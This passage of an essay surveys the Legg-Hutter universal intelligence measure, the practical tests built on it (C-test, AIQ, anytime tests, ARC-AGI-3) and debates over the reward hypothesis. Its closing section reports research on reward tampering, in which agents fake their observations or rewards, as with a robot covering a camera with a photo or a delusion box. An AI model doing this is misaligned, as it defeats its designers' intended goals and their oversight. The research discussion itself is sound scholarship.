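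In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to find a natural weighting of all universal computers by letting them emulate one another at random. Each computer reads random bits until they make it emulate another, which then does the same. Computers that others can emulate with short programs should turn up often. Stable long-run frequencies would have given each computer a natural weight, but Müller proved that the process never settles into them. It is transient, which means that it eventually leaves any given computer and doesn't return. He argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will leave some ambiguity of this kind.

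Hibbard's more practical proposal is to define environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to represent actions and observations as numbers. Short programs in such a language tend to produce smooth responses, so similar actions have similar results, as they often do in the physical world. This approach deliberately gives up neutrality. It still requires choosing a language, but the differences between ordinary languages are likely to matter less than the differences between an ordinary language and a rigged machine.

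### Weighting by experience, or by votes

In 2010, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed weighting environments by how likely an agent is to meet them. Suppose the specialist and the learner from the table spend 90 per cent of their time in the third environment and 5 per cent in each of the others. The specialist then scores 0.91 and the learner about 0.25. If they instead spend 90 per cent of their time in the first environment and 5 per cent in each of the others, the learner scores about 0.72 and the specialist about 0.15.

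These weights describe something real, and they make complex tasks count if the agent often meets them. But they have to come from data about the agent's surroundings, so agents in different surroundings are scored on different scales. An agent could also raise its score by moving somewhere easier. The score is a good measure of how useful an agent is in a known setting, which is a narrower aim than Legg and Hutter's.

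Alexander drops numerical weights and treats environments as voters. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, regardless of how much more. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, if the number of voters is finite, any voting rule that satisfies certain reasonable conditions gives one voter all the power. With infinitely many voters, a mathematical object called a free ultrafilter can be used to construct a rule that avoids this.

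An ultrafilter is a collection of winning blocs of voters. The empty set is not a winning bloc, any set that contains a winning bloc also wins, and the voters shared by two winning blocs form a winning bloc too. Of any set of voters and its complement, exactly one wins. The ultrafilter is free if no single voter forms a winning bloc. Here the voters are environments, and one agent counts as more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a winning bloc. Alexander limits this comparison to deterministic agents and environments.

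Comparing agents with a free ultrafilter completely removes the dominance of simple environments, because no finite set of environments can decide the comparison. This arguably goes too far, since an agent could earn less reward than another in each of the trillion simplest environments and still rank higher.

Comparing agents with an ultrafilter also doesn't remove the arbitrary choice. If one agent does better in the even-numbered environments on a list and another in the odd-numbered ones, the choice of ultrafilter determines which agent ranks higher. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit one, so the comparison cannot be carried out in practice. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different ultrafilters may correspond to different kinds of intelligence.

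In return, he can prove things about intelligence that nobody has proved for Υ. One result concerns teams that act as their first member if the first observation is an even number, and as their second member if it is odd. If both members of one team are more intelligent than their counterparts in another, the first team is more intelligent too. Whether this holds for Υ was an open question when he wrote. It could fail for a measure that averages rewards, because an agent might get its high average from environments in which its team-mate acts instead.

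### Adding punishments

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) narrows the choice of reference machine with a symmetry condition. Rewards run from −1 to 1, and each environment has a dual that turns every reward into an equal punishment and every punishment into an equal reward. A machine is symmetric if each environment has the same complexity as its dual. Almost any machine can be made symmetric by requiring every program to begin with a bit that determines whether to reverse the rewards.

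Each agent also has a dual, which acts as the agent would if it mistook punishments for rewards. On a symmetric machine, the dual's score is the negative of the original agent's. An agent that ignores rewards is its own dual, so it scores 0 on such a machine.

Suppose one environment rewards only left, and its dual punishes left by the same amounts and gives nothing for right. An agent that always goes left gets 1 in the first and −1 in the second, for an average of 0. An agent that tries left and switches if it isn't rewarded gets 1 and −1/2, for an average of 1/4. Under the original measure, an agent can also collect points in environments that reward every agent whatever it does. When each environment is paired with its dual, these points are cancelled by equal punishments. A positive score therefore shows that the agent responds to rewards, so it is better evidence of learning than a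 positive score under the original measure.

Making the reference machine symmetric doesn't prevent rigging. If we make Hibbard's chess machine symmetric, ordinary chess and chess with reversed rewards each get a weight of about 1/4. Deep Blue would score about 0, because it plays to win whether or not winning is punished. But a program that could play only these two games, and used the first rewards to find out which one it was playing, could still come close to the maximum. Alexander and Hutter suggest that this sensitivity to the choice of machine may be an advantage, since one could measure chess intelligence deliberately by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. On that view, any score needs to be reported with the machine used to calculate it.

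### Whether software can have a score of its own

Michael Timothy Bennett draws a more radical conclusion in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that the idea of intelligent software is flawed, because the hardware that interprets a program determines what the program does. The same string of bits might make one robot turn left and another turn right. He calls the separation of software from hardware "computational dualism", by analogy with the separation of mind from body. A related paper, *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), describes hardware as an "abstraction layer" between software and its surroundings, and starts its theory from the environment instead of the agent. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) applies the objection to Legg and Hutter's definition and to Chollet's, and calls both highly subjective.

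As an alternative, Bennett describes the whole system, including its hardware, as part of the environment. He defines intelligence as the ability to generalise, identify causes and adapt, and sets what he regards as objective upper limits on it. He expects artificial general intelligence to be safer but more limited than theories of pure software suggest.

A defender of the measure can answer the part of this objection that concerns the agent's side of the interaction. A bare program has no policy until something runs it, but the definition already allows a program together with its computer to be scored as an agent.

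The weights in the Legg-Hutter measure depend on the reference machine, which interprets the programs that describe environments. No physical fact about the agent determines which machine to use. Somebody must also decide which of the agent's physical movements count as which actions. Changing the machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, so even if a defender of the measure treats the machine as a convention, the choice matters more than the choice of a unit of length. Switching from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

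It would be better to compare agents using many ordinary programming languages as reference machines, and trust only the rankings that hold for nearly all of them. This gives up the claim to a single universal scale. It would work well if Legg and Hutter are right that natural machines mostly give similar results, which nobody has proved.

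## Tests that estimate the score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but because it is a weighted average, one can estimate it from a sample. In 2007, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* sketched a test that would run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results into one number. Researchers have since built several similar tests, though each had to depart from the definition of Υ so that a computer could run it.

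### What has to change

The formula covers infinitely many environments, so a test draws a limited number at random, with simple ones more likely to be drawn. A sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss any particular environment with a weight of one in a billion, but that environment could add at most a billionth to the score.

A practical test has to replace K with a quantity that a program can compute. The usual choice is Kt, from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which counts running time as well as length. Kt(x) is the lowest value of ℓ + log₂ t among all programs that print x, where ℓ is the program's length in bits and t is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time therefore adds as much as one extra bit of length. A 120-bit program that finishes in 2¹⁰ steps has a total of 130, so it counts as a simpler description than a 100-bit program that takes 2⁴⁰ steps, which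 has a total of 140.

Kt is computable because its time term limits the search. Suppose we know a program that prints x and whose length and time terms add up to 60. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than 60 bits and finish in fewer than 2⁶⁰ steps, so we can run every candidate up to that limit and see which ones print x. The search always ends, although it may take far too long to be practical.

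Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose the same trade-off for environments, using the length of any available description instead of the shortest one. They also mention the speed prior, which Schmidhuber devised in 2002 and which favours environments that a computer can run quickly. Both substitutes give less weight to some environments that have a large weight in Υ. For example, the program for a perfect chess opponent can be fairly short if it searches every continuation, but it would take an impractically long time to choose a move.

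A test also has to end, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, use episodes of fixed length. They keep each reward within a fixed range and count all rewards equally. They point out that in practice nobody can tell whether a given program respects the definition's limit on total reward. Discounting would avoid this problem, but it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

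Finally, the agent has to start each environment with no memory of the others, because V(π, μ) is the value of an agent with an empty history. For a program, this means clearing its memory. This is harder to do with people, who can't forget one exercise before they start the next.

### The C-test

José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the C-test in 1998, before Legg and Hutter had their formula. It uses letter sequences like those in ordinary IQ tests, but each item has a calculated complexity. An easy item of this kind is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m because each letter is three places after the last. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x. Starting with the first, every other letter moves back one place in the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. The remaining letters move forward two places at a time, so the answer is g.

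The complexity is Kt, measured on a very small machine with three registers that each hold one letter. The test includes only items for which one explanation is clearly simpler than all the alternatives, which avoids the ambiguity of questions such as how to continue 2, 4, 6, 8.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* describes the C-test's results with people as "intuitively reasonable". Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, reports that C-test scores are closely related to IQ. This is encouraging, but IQ tests contain similar puzzles, so one would expect people's scores on the two to agree. The C-test might not rank machines sensibly, since a machine might be able to solve these puzzles and do nothing else.

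The test also leaves out action. The test-taker looks at a sequence and continues it, so nothing it does affects what it sees next, and it never has to explore. Legg and Hutter object that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Calculating the complexities also takes a lot of computation. According to Legg and Veness, finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than 2 trillion programs.

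### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness avoid that expense by never calculating the complexity of an environment. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient or AIQ, generates random bits until they form a complete program, and uses that program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so they get more weight automatically. The score is then a plain average over N sampled programs:

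AIQ(π) = (1/N) × (V̂(π, p₁) + V̂(π, p₂) + … + V̂(π, p_N))

where V̂(π, p) is the reward that agent π actually collected in one episode with program p. Every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, whereas Υ counts only the shortest. The shortest program usually has the largest effect, so Legg and Veness regard this as a closely related weighting.

#### The language and the filters

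The reference machine runs an extended version of BF, a programming language by Urban Müller with eight symbols. These move a pointer left or right along a tape, raise or lower the number under it, read an input, write an output, and start or end a loop. Any string of these symbols is close to being a valid program, which makes it easy to sample programs from BF. Legg and Veness added a symbol that writes a random number, so environments can involve chance.

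In each cycle, the agent's recent actions are on the program's input tape. The first number the program writes is the reward, rescaled to run from −100 to 100, and the second is the observation. In the standard setting, each number has five possible values. If the latest action comes first on the input tape, the program `,..` reads it and writes it twice, as reward and as observation. The five actions then earn −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, so the agent does best by always choosing the action that earns 100.

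Many random programs are useless as environments, and some never stop. Legg and Veness discard a program if it takes more than 1,000 steps in any cycle, and they end the cycle when a program tries to write more than it should. About 90 per cent of programs then finish in time. Legg and Veness also delete pointless code, such as a step right followed by a step left, and discard programs that don't contain both an instruction to read and one to write.

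One more bit determines whether the program's rewards change sign, as in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of the measure. In half the cases, the `,..` program therefore punishes the highest action and rewards the lowest, and the agent has to find out which version it is in. Random play has an expected score of zero, a baseline that Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had suggested. Discarding programs that never read their input is also fairly harmless, because their two versions would cancel out.

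#### Getting a precise score from fewer runs

Rewards between −100 and 100 can vary a great deal from one program to the next. In the worst case, a plain sample of 10,000 programs would give a margin of error of about 2 points either way, and halving the margin would take four times as many programs. Legg and Veness used several methods to reduce the work:

- They ran the test on many processor cores at once, which made it about ten times as fast.
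- They divided programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contain, and sampled more from groups where the results varied most. Each group kept its true weight in the average. This was worth roughly another factor of four.
- They ran each program twice, once with its rewards reversed. Good luck in one run tends to go with bad luck in the other. For most agents this saved less than a factor of 1.5.
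- They compared agents on the same programs, so that neither could win just by drawing an easier sample.

The last method can greatly reduce the number of programs needed when two agents are alike. Suppose each agent's results have a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation between them is 0.9. With separate samples, the variance of the difference per program is 1,600 + 1,600 = 3,200. With shared programs it is 3,200 − 2 × 0.9 × 1,600 = 320, so a tenth as many programs give the same precision.

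Sampling by groups also shifted effort away from trivial environments. In one test, it cut the proportion of programs with at most ten symbols from almost 40 per cent to 20. Programs of fewer than five symbols produced dull environments, but many with about 30 symbols already looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

#### The agents and their order

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

- Random chooses every action with equal probability.
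- Freq works like Legg and Hutter's table agent, but ignores its observations and records only the average reward for each action.
- Q(0) is the basic form of Q-learning, a method from 1989. It estimates the long-run reward of each action after each observation. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the best next action. An action that pays nothing can therefore get credit for what it leads to.
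- Q(λ) also passes each piece of news back to earlier actions, which speeds up learning.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is the Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI.

With episodes of 100,000 cycles, the scores rose in this order, from zero for Random to the highest for MC-AIXI. With shorter episodes, every learning agent scored lower because it had less time to learn. MC-AIXI lost its lead, but the other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI's model of the environment seems to take longer to learn than the simpler agents' tables, and attempts to make it score as well on short runs failed.

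Legg and Veness then changed the settings. They used 2, 10 and 20 values instead of five, made the observations larger, swapped the order of reward and observation, introduced discounting, and allowed programs more computation. They report much the same results each time, except that agents learned more slowly when there were more actions or observations. Letting MC-AIXI sample more futures per decision consistently raised its score. Lengthening its memory helped only up to about eight bits of recent history.

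The results fit the theory, but the check is fairly weak. The ranking counts as right because it matches what Legg and Veness expected from the agents' designs. They also chose each learning agent's settings by trying many and keeping the best. They acknowledge that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct. They call their result a single data point on the choice of reference machine, and find it somewhat encouraging that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

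### Reproducing the test

The original paper gave few details of the experiments, so the Czech researcher Ondřej Vadinský repeated them with newly sampled programs. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, gives the differences between his best scores and the original ones:

| Agent | Difference after 1,000 cycles | Difference after 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
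| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The agents finished in the same order. The larger differences for MC-AIXI may just reflect different settings, since nobody had recorded the original ones.

Changing the number of actions gave a different result from the one Legg and Veness reported. With more actions, the scores of all agents except Freq fell, MC-AIXI's fell the most, and the agents' ranking changed. Vadinský suspects that the agents' settings were tuned too closely to the five-action version. If so, the test partly measures how well someone has tuned an agent to it.

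He also ran MC-AIXI with 840 combinations of settings, and the results are relevant to the claim that earning reward takes planning. With episodes of 100,000 cycles, agents that considered only the next reward averaged 39.8, while those that looked two to five cycles ahead averaged 49.5. He tested every horizon with the same combinations of other settings, so the gain of almost ten points comes from looking ahead. Nobody designed these environments to require planning, unlike Extended Tiger, where MC-AIXI had also gained from it.

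More memory didn't help, just as it didn't help the table agent when left was always rewarded. Among agents that looked ahead and explored less with experience, those using eight bits of recent history averaged 51.9, and those using 16 or 32 bits averaged 50.0.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that AIQ is reliable overall but has several limits. The scores depend on the reference machine and the settings, and a fair comparison requires finding each agent's best configuration, which takes a lot of computation. The differences between agents are also small, which may mean that the environments aren't complex enough to separate them. *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) reviews the alternatives and still judges AIQ the most suitable practical test available.

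Later work gives some support to his worry about complexity. In *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Zeman (2024) tested two deep learning methods, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation. After short training, both scored lower than ordinary Q-learning, though Proximal Policy Optimisation improved faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. After enough training, their best scores were comparable with those of Q-learning. A neural network has little advantage over a table when there are only a few observations to tell apart, so a test with such small environments may not show what these methods do well. In *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, Vadinský and Dvorák (2025) extended the test to a version of Q-learning that uses neural networks.

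### The anytime test and a trial with people

AIQ uses the same random mixture of environments for every agent. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that adapts to the agent taking it. The idea comes from computerised examinations that set a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still get a score, though the score becomes more accurate as the test runs longer. The test should suit agents of any speed or ability.

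The anYnt project set out to build such tests. *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) describes the aim as a formal test of general intelligence that would work for a wide range of subjects. In 2011 Insa-Cabrera and his colleagues tested a prototype by giving people and a Q-learning program the same environments.

Each environment had three, six or nine states, with random connections between them. Reward and punishment moved through the states along a fixed random path, so the subject had to learn where they would be next. To measure an environment's complexity, the researchers compressed a description of it with gzip. The people and the program being tested did the same task through different interfaces, each natural for its user.

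People did no better than the Q-learning program on the prototype test. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, and so concludes that the prototype fails as a test of universal intelligence. The test did detect something, because the program earned less reward as the environments became more complex, but the paper does not go so far as to call it intelligence.

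Legg and Veness suspect that the choice of environments explains the result. The environments had simple, random patterns, which suit an algorithm better than a person. A program can easily store a table for nine states that a person would struggle to remember, and knowledge of objects, other people or language doesn't help. The result is also consistent with Legg and Hutter's own doubts about how high people would score.

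The trial's result has two possible explanations. The prototype may sample environments badly, or people may have no advantage over Q-learning when nothing in the environment resembles their world. In the second case, the score would be right about these environments, and we would be wrong to expect it to match our ordinary judgement of who is more intelligent. Researchers had used the same kind of judgement to validate AIQ, and those results happened to agree with it.

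### Games, and a chance to practise

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber would choose environments that people already find interesting. They propose writing games in a special description language and sampling from all the games it can express, with simpler games more likely to be chosen. Commercial developers have already produced many carefully tuned games, and a suitable language would make the sampled games meaningful and quick to run. Choosing the language deliberately biases the test, and the researchers accept that this makes it less general.

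Schaul and colleagues also change how learning affects the score. The agent gets a fixed amount of time and first practises without its rewards counting. It chooses when to switch to being examined, and cannot switch back. The game then restarts, and the agent's score is its average reward per completed game from then on. An agent that never switches gets zero. Under Υ, an agent loses reward for every mistake it makes while learning. Schaul and colleagues think this may make agents too cautious to learn much, so that they look less intelligent than they are. They reject scoring improvement instead, because an agent could then play badly on purpose at first.

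Their test also counts thinking time. They prefer that the game continue while the agent decides, so a slow agent loses opportunities. They average the rewards instead of adding them up, since otherwise a "hyperactive" agent could get a high total by making random moves extremely fast.

Each round of testing doubles the number of environments and varies their time budgets to cover both short and long games. In a round of eight environments, four get the basic time budget, two get twice as much, one gets four times as much and one gets eight. The test spends similar amounts of time on each budget except the longest, and the examiner can add rounds until the result is precise enough.

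### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this interactive kind today is the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, which builds on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* describes it as a test in which AI agents play video games. The agent gets no instructions in words, so it has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. An agent in the Legg-Hutter framework is in much the same position.

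The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both from September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects every company's models to the test in the same way. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

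Both scores depend on the software around the model as well as the model itself. In Legg and Hutter's terms, they are the scores of two different agents, because a system that loses its earlier reasoning may act differently after the same history. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter gives a better idea of what Astra can achieve with suitable software.

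These two figures don't estimate Υ either. People designed the ARC-AGI-3 games, whereas an estimate of Υ needs environments drawn by program length, most of which a person wouldn't recognise as games. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore not a sample average for any defined set of environments, and we can't attach a margin of error to it as we can with AIQ. The test also compares systems with human players, and Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid a human yardstick. But its games demand much richer exploration than a five-symbol BF program usually does, so it may be a better guide to how a system would handle an unfamiliar task that people care about. ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

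### One number or a profile

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither named a definition or a test. On 10 September 2026, after both statements, the AGI Society compared Astra's results against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to ARC-AGI. It included the anytime test among the more general measures. It found evidence on several dimensions, none on some others, and no test of AGI that researchers generally accept.

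In March, Google DeepMind had proposed reporting progress as a profile of separate cognitive faculties instead of one number. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on psychology and neuroscience to compare a system's capabilities with human cognitive abilities. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build the tests.

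Legg co-wrote the paper, although his earlier definition deliberately named no faculties and took no account of human beings. A profile can show that a system reasons well but learns badly, which a single score such as Υ would hide, and it doesn't require a reference machine. But someone still has to choose the list of faculties, and ranking two systems with different strengths still requires deciding how much each faculty counts.

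### Large language models

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of Υ for a large language model, but several recent tests borrow parts of the theory. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests leading models on compression and prediction, using the mathematics of program length instead of questions with human answers. *Artificiality's First Exam* (October 2026) adapts the C-test for language models. Neither is a substitute for Υ, which measures the reward an agent earns by acting.

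*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) cites Legg and Hutter's definition but measures a model's intelligence by its average score on ordinary benchmarks in knowledge, coding and mathematics. It compares that average with how well the model compresses text. The average covers several kinds of task, but people chose the tasks and their weights, and most language models had already been trained on a great deal of text about all of them.

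Running AIQ on a language model would be possible but expensive. With 10,000 programs and episodes of 100,000 cycles, the model would have to choose a billion actions, which would cost a million dollars at a tenth of a cent per action. Episodes of 1,000 cycles would cost a hundredth as much, but they would favour agents that learn quickly, as they did when MC-AIXI lost its lead.

The examiner would also have to decide what it means to reset the model. Starting a new conversation for each environment clears the history but not what the model learned in training. Legg and Hutter's definition allows this because it doesn't subtract prior knowledge, and they suggested letting agents train on sample environments before the test. Random sampling would still make it hard to prepare answers, because nobody would have run most of the longer programs before.

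## Whether reward can represent every goal

Universal intelligence scores an agent only by the reward it earns, so it measures the ability to achieve goals only if rewards can represent goals. Some goals may be impossible to express as a reward rule. Even where a suitable rule exists, an agent may find a way to collect the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

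Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), stated the reward hypothesis in 2004. According to this hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they use reward to set every agent's goal.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, suggests that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger needs perception to pick good nuts, memory to find them again, and social intelligence to mislead thieves. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness needs many of the same abilities. This claim differs from Sutton's hypothesis that reward can represent every goal, because it concerns the abilities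 an agent develops by pursuing any one reward.

Silver and colleagues claim that the abilities will arise from many simple rewards if the environment is rich enough. This is stronger than the claim that a designer could reward each ability directly, for example by rewarding grammatical sentences. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, a program whose only reward came at the end of a game of Go, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, though nobody had rewarded either directly.

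Legg and Hutter need many environments because a stored list of actions can solve any single one that doesn't involve chance. For Silver and colleagues, one rich environment is enough because their agents have limited memory. An agent might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, take up hunting or farming, and face locusts or war. It can't store the right actions for every life it could lead, so it has to learn. This is a good reply to the problem of the stored list, but it depends on a memory limit that Legg and Hutter left out of their definition.

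TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague as to be almost meaningless, and complains that the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint is partly justified, because almost any behaviour maximises some reward. Showing that an ability helps an agent earn reward is therefore weak evidence that the pursuit of reward produced it. AlphaZero is better evidence, but it is limited to board games with exact rules. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, denies that reward maximisation explains learning, perception, language or imitation. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count Sutton's hypothesis as one of the dogmas that have shaped the field.

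Peter Vamplew and others replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accept that intelligent agents maximise reward but deny that the reward can always be a single number. They would give the agent a separate number for each objective, much as an animal has separate drives for food and water. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (2022), Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley raise the same objection about machines meant to respect human values.

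Separate numbers help an agent adapt when priorities change. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for each parcel and loses 1 for each unit of energy. Route A delivers 10 parcels for 4 units, a total of 6, and route B delivers 7 for 2 units, a total of 5. If the penalty for energy doubles, A's total falls to 2 and B's to 3. A robot that recorded parcels and energy separately can work out immediately that B is now better. One that recorded only the totals has to try both routes again. But this is an objection to learning from reward alone, and Legg and Hutter's agents also get observations, which could include the parcels delivered and the energy used.

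### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Most work on reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that these rewards cannot express some tasks. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the maximum and every other policy earns less.

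In one example, an agent must choose a different action in each of two states, a task that no Markov reward can express. Suppose a robot alternates between rooms A and B and turns left or right in each. With a Markov reward, its total is the sum of two parts, one for its choice in A and one for its choice in B. Suppose also that left in A with right in B earns the maximum, M, and that right in A with left in B does too. Together these two policies earn 2M. The two unacceptable policies, left in both rooms and right in both rooms, consist of the same four parts, so together they also earn 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, the same as the acceptable policies. A Markov reward also cannot express the instruction to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

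Tasks that no Markov reward can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

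Legg and Hutter's rewards may depend on the whole history, so most of these examples don't apply to their measure. The environment can reward the robot in room B only if it turned the other way in room A. The alternation environment, which rewards an agent when its last two actions differed, works this way.

Another of the 2021 examples does apply here. If a task concerns what an agent would do in a state it never reaches, no reward can express the task, because acceptable and unacceptable policies produce the same histories. This matters little for goals about what actually happens, but it matters more if a designer wants a machine that would behave well in an emergency that never comes.

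Abel and colleagues also show that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by making the reward rule part of each environment. As a result, their formula provides no way to identify the same goal in two environments, although their informal definition separates goals from environments.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

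Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what goals must be like for Sutton's hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that give each history some probability. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
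- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four are the axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded expected utility theory. Preferences satisfy them exactly when each history can be given a number, its utility, so that the preferred option is always the one with the highest expected utility. The environment can then give the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in utility. If an event raises the utility of the history from 0.3 to 0.5, the reward is 0.2.

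This reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from event to event, exists if and only if the fifth axiom also holds. The robot's task violates that axiom because turning left in room A reverses which turn is better in room B.

Legg and Hutter also score agents by an expected total, so they need the first four axioms but not the fifth. Independence is the most contentious of the four. Suppose a taxi should be as fast as possible while keeping the chance of a crash on each trip to at most 1 in 1,000. Driving fast saves 10 minutes but has a crash risk of 2 in 1,000, while driving slowly saves no time and carries no risk. Fast driving breaks the limit, so slow driving is better. Tossing a coin to choose between them is better still, because it saves 5 minutes on average at a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000.

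No reward produces this ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is halfway between those of the other two. If the penalty for a crash is less than 5,000 minutes' worth of reward, the taxi should always drive fast, and if it is more, the taxi should always drive slowly. Bowling and colleagues conclude that goals with constraints of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. Regulators often set limits like this one, although one could call such goals irrational. Over many trips, a reward that depends on history could approximate this goal if the taxi received it only when it had driven fast on no more than half of them.

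Completeness is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy, which some philosophers think cannot be compared. With a reward, any two options must be either ranked or treated as equal.

Legg and Hutter also require that rewards are never negative and that their total never exceeds 1. Rescaling makes many goals fit these limits, but not a goal such as "never break the vase", where breaking it late is as bad as breaking it early. Suppose an agent that never breaks the vase earns a total of 1. By some cycle it must already have received at least 0.99. It can then break the vase and keep what it has earned, because later rewards cannot be negative. The nearest available goal is to keep the vase intact for as long as possible, with later cycles counting for less and less.

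### Getting the reward without achieving the goal

Legg and Hutter do not let the agent set its own reward directly, because that would make their framework meaningless. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. In many computable environments, however, the agent can still affect whatever produces the reward.

Suppose a robot is rewarded according to how clean a kitchen looks to a camera. Cleaning earns 80 per cent of the maximum reward, because children keep making a mess, while taping a photograph of a spotless kitchen over the lens earns the full amount. The measure therefore gives a robot that uses the photograph a higher value in this environment than one that cleans. This is correct by the measure's own standard, because the environment defines the goal, and this environment rewards a clean picture. Υ thus measures how well an agent achieves the goals that rewards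 define, which may not be the goals their designer intended.

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this gap in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace its observations, including its reward, with anything it likes. They consider four agents that plan as AIXI does but value different things:

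- The reinforcement-learning agent values reward. It programs the box to show the maximum reward in every cycle.
- The goal-seeking agent has a built-in goal, defined by what it observes. It programs the box to show it the observations that count as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent values correct predictions. It makes the box produce a sequence that is trivial to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent values observations that rule out hypotheses about the world. It has no lasting use for the box, because a display that it programmed itself teaches it nothing new.

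The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive because it can fail even though it has no reward channel to corrupt. Its goal is built in, but if it judges success by its observations and can control them, it can make itself observe success without achieving the goal. The knowledge-seeking agent keeps observing the real world, but it places no value on achieving anything there.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, describes a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 to show how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with the reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. The agent can find out which it is by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

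Their argument rests on six assumptions:

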